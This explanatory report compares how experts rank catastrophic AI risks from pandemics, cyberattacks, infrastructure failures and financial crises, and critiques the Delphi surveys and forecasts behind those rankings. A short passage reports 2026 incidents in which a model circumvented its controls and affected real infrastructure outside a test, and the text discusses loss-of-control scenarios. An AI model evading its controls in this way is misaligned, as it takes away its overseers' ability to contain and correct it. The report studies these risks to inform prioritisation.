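# Comparing catastrophic AI risks: how experts rank biological, cyber, infrastructure and financial scenarios

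## The four kinds of scenario and what it means to rank them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes or worsens an event that harms people on a very large scale. Four such events are pandemics, large cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and financial crises. Governments, AI companies and insurers cannot prepare equally for all of them, so they have reason to ask which deserves the most concern. Experts disagree, partly because they interpret limited evidence differently and partly because they have answered different questions. They also define "catastrophic" differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word once a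 risk affects about a tenth of the world's population.

### Four pathways from an AI system to mass harm

A pathway is a causal route from an AI system to mass harm. Chin breaks each pathway into a hazard (something that could do harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence. For deliberate attacks, Chin treats the AI model's capability as the hazard, since the same capability can help a medical researcher or a poisoner.

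In the biological scenario, AI helps someone make or release a pathogen that causes an epidemic. Chin's version starts when a developer releases a biological design tool, an AI system that researchers use to design biological molecules. With the tool's help, a malicious user designs and produces an agent, then releases it, and people fall ill and die. The AI need not contribute anything new to science. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. The models were making steps on existing routes easier, or opening those steps to more people.

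The cyber pathway covers AI-enabled attacks on computers and data, whose harm is mainly economic. It includes fraud, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, and to write a worm that exploits it. The worm spreads, and the companies lose their records and cannot take orders or ship goods until they rebuild their systems. Something similar happened without AI when the NotPetya malware spread through unpatched Windows computers, stopped the shipping company Maersk for a week and caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. Chin calls this pathway less direct than the biological one, because the damage depends on what the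 attacker hits.

In the infrastructure pathway, physical services such as power or water fail because of an AI-enabled attack or an error by an AI system that runs them. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines an attack that costs the United States $100 billion. The attackers use AI to help them either damage critical grid equipment or start and sustain a cascading blackout. GovAI estimates that the blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cost that much. Like the worm, such an attack enters through computers, but it belongs to the infrastructure pathway because the harm comes from the loss of electricity.

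In the financial pathway, AI-driven trading, shared models or attacks on payment systems set off a crisis across the financial system. People who study AI catastrophes have given it less attention, and Chin's list of six catastrophic AI risks has no financial entry. The best-documented worry is about shared suppliers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a small number of companies supply the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, and that customers have few alternatives. If several large banks ran their payment checks on one company's model and it went down on a busy weekday, each bank could hold back payments it was unable to check. Other banks that were counting on the money could then start to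 hoard cash, causing a shortage of credit. Apart from the reliance on a few suppliers, this chain of events is conjecture.

### Misuse, accident and autonomous action

Each of these scenarios can begin in three ways: someone uses AI to do harm on purpose (misuse), something goes wrong unintentionally (accident), or an AI system acts against its operators' wishes (autonomous action).

The worm and the grid attack above begin with misuse and the bank failure with an accident, but each could start differently. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a study of AI in science, points out that biological harm has long come from both malicious use of knowledge and laboratory accidents. AI that speeds up biological design may add to both. On the power grid, energy companies already use AI to help control the flow of power from scattered solar panels and batteries, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university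 research laboratory. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI improves the demand forecasts that operators use to schedule reserves and avoid rolling blackouts. If a forecast badly underestimated demand on the coldest evening of the year, operators who relied on it would be short of reserves, and the power could fail without an attack.

Two sets of incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 show how an accident differs from autonomous action, though neither came close to a catastrophe. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, a model at OpenAI circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure outside the test. At Anthropic, misconfigured test environments let models reach and affect outside systems. Human error played a large part in Anthropic's case, while OpenAI's was much closer to a system acting against its operators'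 wishes.

The line between risks caused by humans and risks caused by AI is often unclear. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 published frameworks and tried to record whether a human or an AI caused each one. For about a fifth of the risks they coded, the cause was either ambiguous or an interaction between the two.

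The extreme form of autonomous action is called "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition doesn't specify what harm follows, which people who rank risks can easily miss. Chin illustrates a sudden loss of control with a scenario from a work of fiction, in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. Biological weapons would cause many of those deaths. An expert who must rank "loss of control" against "biological weapons" therefore has to guess which heading those deaths fall under, and may count them twice.

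Slattery and colleagues instead classify loss of control as an effect. One reason to do so is that people might survive, even in comfort, yet permanently lose the power to decide their own future. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists the complete marginalisation of humanity as a possible outcome, while noting that outcomes would vary in severity. Permanent disempowerment is a real worry, but it can't be measured in deaths or dollars as a blackout can, so a comparison of the four pathways leaves it out. For harms that can be measured this way, loss of control is a way for a scenario to start. It also need not end in disaster. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that partial losses of control are common in society and that well-arranged systems can absorb them.

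### Four questions behind one ranking

"Which risk is worst?" can mean at least four things.

A ranking can compare scenarios by magnitude, meaning how much harm each would do if it happened, in deaths, money or another stated unit. It can also compare them by likelihood, the probability that each happens within a stated period. The period matters because a steady 1% chance per year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

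Expected loss joins the two. It is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its magnitude, summed over all the outcomes:

E = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Here p is an outcome's probability in a given year and m is its magnitude. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from an insurer's version of the same idea, which allows for repeated events. The total loss up to time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of events by then and each Z is the size of one loss. If events occur at a steady average rate and the size of a loss does not depend on the number of events, the expected total is the yearly rate times the number of years times the average loss. An average can mislead when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total.

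The remaining two questions are about uplift and tractability. Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. A risk can be enormous even if AI contributes little to it, as natural pandemics show. To measure uplift, researchers must compare the world with how it would be without the AI system, which nobody can observe directly. They should also subtract the harm that AI prevents. For example, forecasting software that might fail a grid operator also helps prevent blackouts in the meantime. Tractability is how much a given amount of effort or money would reduce a risk.

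An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a cyber outbreak has a 10% chance each year of costing $10 billion and a 1% chance of costing $100 billion. Its expected loss is 0.10 × $10 billion + 0.01 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance each year of costing $5 trillion, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $5,000 billion = $5 billion a year. Suppose also that AI has doubled the chances of the cyber outbreak but raised the chance of the pandemic by only a ninth, and that spending $100 million a year on prevention would remove either 20% of the cyber risk or 5% of the pandemic risk.

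| Question | Cyber outbreak | Engineered pandemic | Greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a year | 11% | 0.1% | Cyber |
| Largest loss | $100 billion | $5 trillion | Pandemic |
| Expected loss per year | $2 billion | $5 billion | Pandemic |
| Part of expected loss due to AI | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Cyber |
| Expected loss that $100 million removes | $0.4 billion | $0.25 billion | Cyber |

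A government that cared only about money should spend an additional $100 million on the cyber outbreak, even though the pandemic's expected loss is two and a half times as large. So two experts could agree on every figure in the table and still rank the scenarios in opposite orders.

Experts do mix these questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. One participant reported concentrating on risks that were less preventable, built into the structure of society and potentially irreversible. That is a defensible way to choose, but it is mostly a judgement about tractability and permanence. A participant who went by likely death toll would be answering a different question. The World Internet Conference sorts situations by potential consequences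 and by "urgency", which combines the harm already under way, the speed at which it spreads and the time left to intervene. By that measure, fraud can be more urgent than a pandemic even if nobody thinks it could do more damage.

### Where the pathways join

The four pathways can overlap in an actual disaster. Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophic risk include AI-written malware that cripples a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure, so a single attack could combine the cyber, infrastructure and financial pathways. If it stops payments, firms cannot pay wages or suppliers, and lenders begin to wonder which of their borrowers will fail. If it stops electricity, hospitals are in trouble as soon as their backup power runs out. Smaller cyberattacks have already disrupted infrastructure. BlueDot Impact recounts how ransomware led the American company Colonial Pipeline to shut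 down its fuel lines and pay a $4.4 million ransom.

These links make the pathways harder to rank, because the result depends on which harms are counted under each one. An analyst who counts only lost data and lost business will find cyberattacks far less harmful than one who also counts the patients who die when an attack causes a blackout. The harms can also make each other worse, since a week without power would kill more people during an epidemic than in a healthy year. Chin uses the word "polycrisis" for several risks that play out at once but, like most researchers, analyses each risk separately.

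Published categories can make expert rankings harder to interpret. Slattery and colleagues put cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons (including biological ones) and mass harm into one subdomain of their classification. An expert who gives that subdomain a high score may be thinking of a computer worm or a plague, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Ranking events that have not happened

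The rankings cannot be checked against a historical record, because no AI-caused event on this scale is known to have occurred on any of the four pathways. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment describes real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risks as limited. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. The $100 billion blackout in GovAI's scenario would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

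Chin's historical precedents had little or nothing to do with modern AI. They include the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and Stuxnet, a worm that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The closest precedent for the financial pathway is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order and the high-speed trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. Prices rebounded within half an hour. These cases show that such mechanisms exist, but they are weak evidence of how often AI would trigger them or how much it would amplify them.

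Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Almost all the events that experts rank are in the second group, and researchers cannot survey anyone about the third. Bengio and colleagues add that there is solid data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while for others researchers depend on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A ranking of the four pathways therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: surveys of experts, forecasts, official assessments, loss records from disasters in which AI played no part, experiments that measure uplift, reports of smaller incidents, and step-by-step risk models.

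## Surveys that rate many AI risks together

The most direct way to find out how experts rank catastrophic scenarios is to ask about all of them in one survey, but researchers have rarely done this. Earlier surveys mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from June 2026 designed to compare the risks with one another. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland in Australia. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and rated 24 risks. They put AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top on every overall measure. But they gave the two a single joint score, so the results don't show whether a government should worry more about an engineered pandemic or a computer worm.

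### How the experts gave their ratings

A Delphi study keeps its experts anonymous so that a few confident or famous people can't sway the rest. Participants first rated the risks online in September 2025 and could add written reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the group's latest ratings and comments and could revise their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

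Reading other people's reasons can also show participants that they have misunderstood a question or missed something. One participant first rated schools and universities as "minimally" vulnerable to networks of interacting AI systems, then raised the rating to "highly" after reading the other comments. Experts still differed sharply after the rounds over how likely a catastrophe is.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety research, or at least three substantial research contributions in the field. Almost half worked at universities, about 5% in government and 4% at companies that build the most advanced AI models. About 79% were from North America or Europe. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others put themselves forward. The researchers acknowledge that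 people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts, which would push the estimates up.

The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, the classification by Slattery and colleagues. Participants said which of the risks they had expertise in and rated the severity of only those. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving a catastrophe a 20% chance. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and to democracy. Three of the ten bear most directly on the four pathways:

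| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
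| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power |

MIT FutureTech told participants to use the highest severity level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. For example, GovAI's $100 billion blackout would rate as severe based on the power failure, since it stays within one country, but its cost would bring it to the threshold of catastrophic.

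### Chances of a catastrophe by 2030

The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
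| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means an AI system has abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries to build and release AI quickly. "Power centralization" is the concentration of wealth and influence with whoever controls the most powerful systems.

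These are high numbers. A 21% chance over five years is equivalent to a steady chance of about 4.6% a year. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their estimates for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even when they assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective countermeasures.

The 18 figures cannot be combined to give the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the answer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but the researchers warn against reading the results that way. They never asked for this overall chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The risks also overlap, so one disaster could count under several headings.

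The order of the top five is much less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average varies. A value of 17.5% lies inside all five intervals. With overlapping intervals and a gap of half a percentage point, there is little reason to insist that dangerous capabilities are worse than weapons and cyberattacks, although the overlap doesn't prove that the two averages are the same. The intervals also don't measure whether the experts are right. If all 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had made the same mistake, the interval would be wrong despite being very narrow.

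Three risks tie at a mean severity of 3.49, and that average hides a further problem. To calculate it, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and weight each number by its probability:

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Averaging the levels treats them as equally far apart, but the scale is ordinal, so it ranks harms and doesn't measure how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose one risk is equally likely to do substantial or severe harm, and another is equally likely to do minor or catastrophic harm. Both average 3.5. If each loss is the smallest its level allows, the first risk has an expected loss of about $50 million and the second about $50 billion. A government that used the averages to divide its budget would give both risks the same amount.

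The published results show this to a lesser degree. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same mean, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe. Power centralization has a slightly lower mean than competitive dynamics but a higher chance of catastrophe, so their order depends on the measure. If the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe alone, false information would drop out of the top five. AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals, would overtake it, with a chance of about 17%.

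The researchers respond that they published the full distribution of points for each risk as well as the mean. They describe the 10% line as a convenient reference point and caution that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move some risks across it. This response is reasonable, and anyone interested in catastrophes should use the share of points on the top level instead of the mean.

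### Pandemics and cyberattacks under one heading

Slattery and colleagues' classification puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category, "weapons and cyberattacks", along with autonomous, chemical and nuclear weapons. The researchers accept that broad categories may have hidden important distinctions. They argue that splitting the categories would have asked too much of participants over three rounds, because the survey was already long, with two severity scenarios for each risk and further questions about 14 sectors of the economy.

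The distinction between this category and "dangerous capabilities" doesn't separate biology from computing either. The researchers put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, accident or a misaligned system. They concede that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. This overlap fits poorly with their reason for choosing the classification, which was that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks.

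Even a co-author's explanation of the results doesn't clearly separate weapons from cyberattacks. In an interview reported by Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery said that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is good at coding and modern infrastructure runs on software that attackers can search for flaws. These reasons concern cyberattacks, while help with chemical and biological weapons came up in the same interview under dangerous capabilities.

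The researchers published five of the participants' written comments on weapons and cyberattacks. Four concern digital attacks, and the fifth mentions tools for biology and chemistry only in passing. If those comments are typical, the 21% is mostly a judgement about cyberattacks. But the researchers picked them from a larger pool, partly because each added something different, so they are weak evidence of what the 84 participants were thinking.

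One participant did list the two threats separately, as the first and second of three chief concerns. This participant said AI-enabled cyberattacks were "already underway", whereas AI *could* help untrained people make existing chemical or biological weapons and help specialists make new ones. Another described both bioengineering and cyber operations as improbable but very harmful. A third thought that specialised biology models would pose "massive" risks if they advanced. None of the three gave separate probabilities for biological and cyber harm, and three comments would be too few to establish a ranking even if they had.

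It would also help to know how many of the 84 participants understood biology. They had to qualify as experts on AI risk, but they didn't have to know about pathogens. They chose their own fields from a list that had one entry for the whole category, so an expert in testing computer networks who had never worked on disease could legitimately rate it.

Another difficulty is that the survey question asked how likely each level of harm was over five years without specifying whether the harm had to come from a single event. This ambiguity probably affects cyberattacks more than pandemics. One comment on cyberattacks uses $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level. Another, on false information, uses the same figure and expresses doubt that anyone could keep the total below $100 billion over five years. Since $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, both comments appear to add up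 every loss in the period.

An expert who adds up the steady losses from cybercrime may consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who pictures a single enormous attack may think it very unlikely. If the first gives 100% and the second 5%, their average is about 52%, which describes neither view. The ambiguity matters less for pandemics because one outbreak would account for most of the harm. In a survey about single events, cyberattacks might therefore rank lower relative to pandemics.

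The researchers had found a related problem when they tested the survey on six experts. They had planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but some risks already cost more than that every year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. One participant asked which level to choose for them. NotPetya, one of the best-known destructive cyberattacks, caused more than $10 billion in losses and falls into this gap, so an expert who expected a similar attack had to choose the level above or below.

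One participant also asked whether the survey meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI, known as uplift. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, their lost pay would total $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society were flourishing. For cyberattacks, an expert who counted all the damage from attacks involving AI would give a much higher estimate than one who subtracted what the same criminals would have stolen anyway. The study's figures combine estimates based on these different readings in unknown proportions.

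### Finance and infrastructure as victims

The survey's 24 risks do not include financial crises or critical infrastructure failures as separate entries. However, its scale of harm includes financial loss and infrastructure damage, and respondents also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

Across most risks, experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, scored especially high for disinformation and loss of privacy. National security scored especially high for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Finance and insurance scored high for fraud, security flaws in AI systems and AI safety failures. One participant attributed the financial ratings to direct attacks, such as fraud and market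 manipulation, and to trouble with regulators after an AI system fails.

Participants rated how vulnerable each sector is to a risk, considering how much the sector interacts with or depends on AI and how much harm it would suffer if something went wrong. A bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud every week would be highly vulnerable even if its losses never spread to other banks, whereas the financial pathway involves losses that do spread. A high score for finance therefore does not show whether a serious crisis would occur. The study's main sponsor was Commonwealth Bank of Australia. According to the researchers, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

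MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses sectors that are too broad to help much with infrastructure. It groups utilities with transport, warehousing and shops, so a rating for that group could reflect worries about power stations or about supermarkets. Civil society organisations fall under "accommodation, food, and other services", a sector that scored low overall. One participant objected that attacks on charities can do unusual harm, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

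The participants did think about financial and infrastructure disasters, but their comments on them are scattered across several risks. One comment on competitive dynamics mentions a rogue AI that takes down critical infrastructure and a financial meltdown that starts when many AI agents act alike. Under AI misalignment, one participant imagines an AI system with control of laboratory experiments that makes a virus while trying to solve a human problem, and the virus escapes. Under "lack of capability or robustness", another worries about fragile AI components in national infrastructure that have no backup. The definitions and comments together suggest where an expert might have counted each pathway:

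| Pathway | Categories that could include it |
|---|---|
| Biological | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; AI misalignment |
| Cyber | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; AI security vulnerabilities; fraud and scams |
| Infrastructure | Weapons and cyberattacks; AI misalignment; competitive dynamics; lack of robustness |
| Financial | Multi-agent risks; competitive dynamics; fraud and scams; lack of robustness |

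Adding up the scores in each row would not produce a ranking of the pathways. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" appears in three rows, so its points would be counted three times, and most of the points for "competitive dynamics" may be unrelated to banks or power stations. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is a risk that creates other risks, so including it could lead to the same double counting as including loss of control.

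### Experts who rate their own fields

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Specialists know more about their subject, but they may also worry about it more, as the researchers admit. Different groups also rated different risks, so if specialists in false information happen to be calmer than specialists in weapons, false information will score lower even if the danger is the same.

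The researchers avoided this problem in one question by showing all 272 participants the full list of risks and asking them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer agree on basic facts because AI feeds them misinformation that suits their beliefs.

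The high position of weapons and cyberattacks therefore doesn't depend only on the specialists' scores. But their lead over power centralization was narrow, at about nine people out of 272, and respondents were divided. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks received only about twice that.

The question also left "concerned" undefined, and participants interpreted it differently. One chose risks that were already causing harm and did not depend on a speculative breakthrough. Another considered likelihood and scale of harm together, which is close to estimating expected loss. The participant who looked for risks that were hard to prevent or reverse left out privacy breaches, though they considered them highly probable, because institutions would probably learn to deal with them. Such differences may explain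 why overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The researchers themselves suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture well.

A harder objection is that knowing a lot about AI risk doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. The researchers did not choose participants for their forecasting record. They argue that generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. In defence of their results, they say the estimates agree with those from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That margin is wide enough for a forecaster to put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons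 and cyberattacks at about 2% where the experts put it at 21%.

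## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Researchers design forecasting studies to avoid two weaknesses of the Delphi survey. Participants predict whether clearly defined events will happen by a fixed date, and they include superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions. Most of those predictions were about politics and economics over short periods, so it is uncertain how well the skill carries over to AI or to the year 2100.

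These forecasts differ on which pathway is most likely. When an event needs to kill only 50 people to count, forecasters mostly expect it to come from an infrastructure failure or a cyberattack. The forecasts only partly support the conclusion that biology comes first once the threshold is high enough.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The most recent comparison is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a continuing survey. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, researchers asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, while the public's figure was 35%.

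Experts and superforecasters also agreed that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% (experts) or 18% (superforecasters) by 2031. That is lower than the 21% that Delphi participants gave to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, even though their definition required more than a million deaths or the same $100 billion. The two sets of numbers can't both be right, because a more narrowly defined event can't be more likely. Some Delphi participants seem to have added up five years of losses, which would inflate their answers. The Delphi figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's figures are based on medians.

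Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by a lower tier of transport accidents and deliberate human weaponization of AI. A biological attack would presumably fall under weaponization, along with attacks using other kinds of weapon. The reported causes don't include a financial crisis.

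This order looks very different from what people in the industry say they fear. When journalists asked AI leaders about their worst fear for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all of them named a killer pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. But the same article calls that scenario unlikely. Both answers can be sincere and correct, because the panel named the most likely source of an event that passes a low threshold, while the AI leaders named the worst thing they could imagine.

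The panel also forecast the losses that cybercrime victims will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion of 2022. Experts gave forecasts conditional on different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

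| Losses reported to the FBI | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. Many respondents expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. So these forecasts are mostly about steady losses from fraud and are little help in judging the chance of a single catastrophic attack.

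Only part of the $24 billion gap in 2031 can be read as damage that faster AI progress would cause. The two columns already differ by $6 billion in 2026, a year that was almost half over when the panel answered, and rapid progress between 2027 and 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026. Experts may have reasoned that if AI is going to advance that quickly, it is probably already more useful to criminals than it seems. This is a sensible way to make a conditional forecast, but it means that the gap partly reflects different assumptions about how useful AI already is to criminals.

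### Why a low threshold favours cyberattacks and infrastructure failures

The panel's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in costs, which is low for deaths and high for money. It implicitly equates one death with $2 billion. A collision between two crowded trains, caused by an error in AI-run signalling, could meet it. A cyberattack might have to cost up to ten times as much as NotPetya to qualify on cost, but it would also qualify if it shut enough hospitals for 50 patients to die. Many everyday services can kill 50 people when they fail, so infrastructure failures could meet the threshold in many ways.

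The likelihood of an event that kills more than a given number of people depends on how often that kind of event happens and how quickly it becomes rarer as the death toll rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infrastructure failure that kills at least 50 people has a 5% chance of happening each year, and that every tenfold increase in deaths makes it ten times less likely. A biological release that kills at least 50 people has only a 0.5% chance each year, but a tenfold increase in deaths only halves it.

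| Deaths (at least) | Infrastructure failure, per year | Biological release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.125% |
| 50,000 | 0.005% | 0.063% |

Infrastructure failures are ten times as likely as biological releases in the first row, but biological releases are more than ten times as likely in the last, so the ranking depends on which threshold the researcher picks. Real risks may follow this pattern, because an infection can pass from person to person long after the release, while engineers can usually contain and repair a failed power grid.

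Counting financial damage in a question raises forecasts, as setting a low death toll does. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a summary of public forecasts, reports that users of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, gave a 32% chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. That was higher than their estimate for a disaster that killed 100,000 people before 2029, although a million deaths is the harder condition. The million-death question also accepted economic damage and deliberate misuse, and the summary suggests that bettors expected AI to cause heavy economic damage without killing nearly that many people.

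Such sites need careful reading because obvious mistakes may go uncorrected when few people bet on a question. At one point Manifold showed a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Both can't be right, since any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

### An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths

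The best forecasts of catastrophes that would kill more than 50 people without ending civilisation are about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so they were much better placed to judge this pathway than a general panel of AI specialists.

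The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen capabilities that language models might have and asked how the risk would change if tests in early 2026 showed that models had them. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. On that assumption, the median rose to 1.5%. Several other capabilities produced increases of about the same size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

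Even a 0.3% annual risk is serious. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 300 lives a year at 0.3% and 1,500 at 1.5%. The true expected loss would be higher, possibly much higher, because an epidemic could kill more than 100,000 people.

Most experts thought that models would reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team on the virology test in April 2025. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another of the capabilities. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that the risk for 2028 is around 1.5%, five times their baseline.

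A later study suggests that experts don't believe this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The participants were not the same group, so the result doesn't show that any particular expert failed to follow through. But either the new participants hadn't heard about o3's result or they doubted that a good score on a written test makes an epidemic much more likely. Either way, the earlier jump to 1.5% looks less like a prediction that would come true once the models improved.

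These forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

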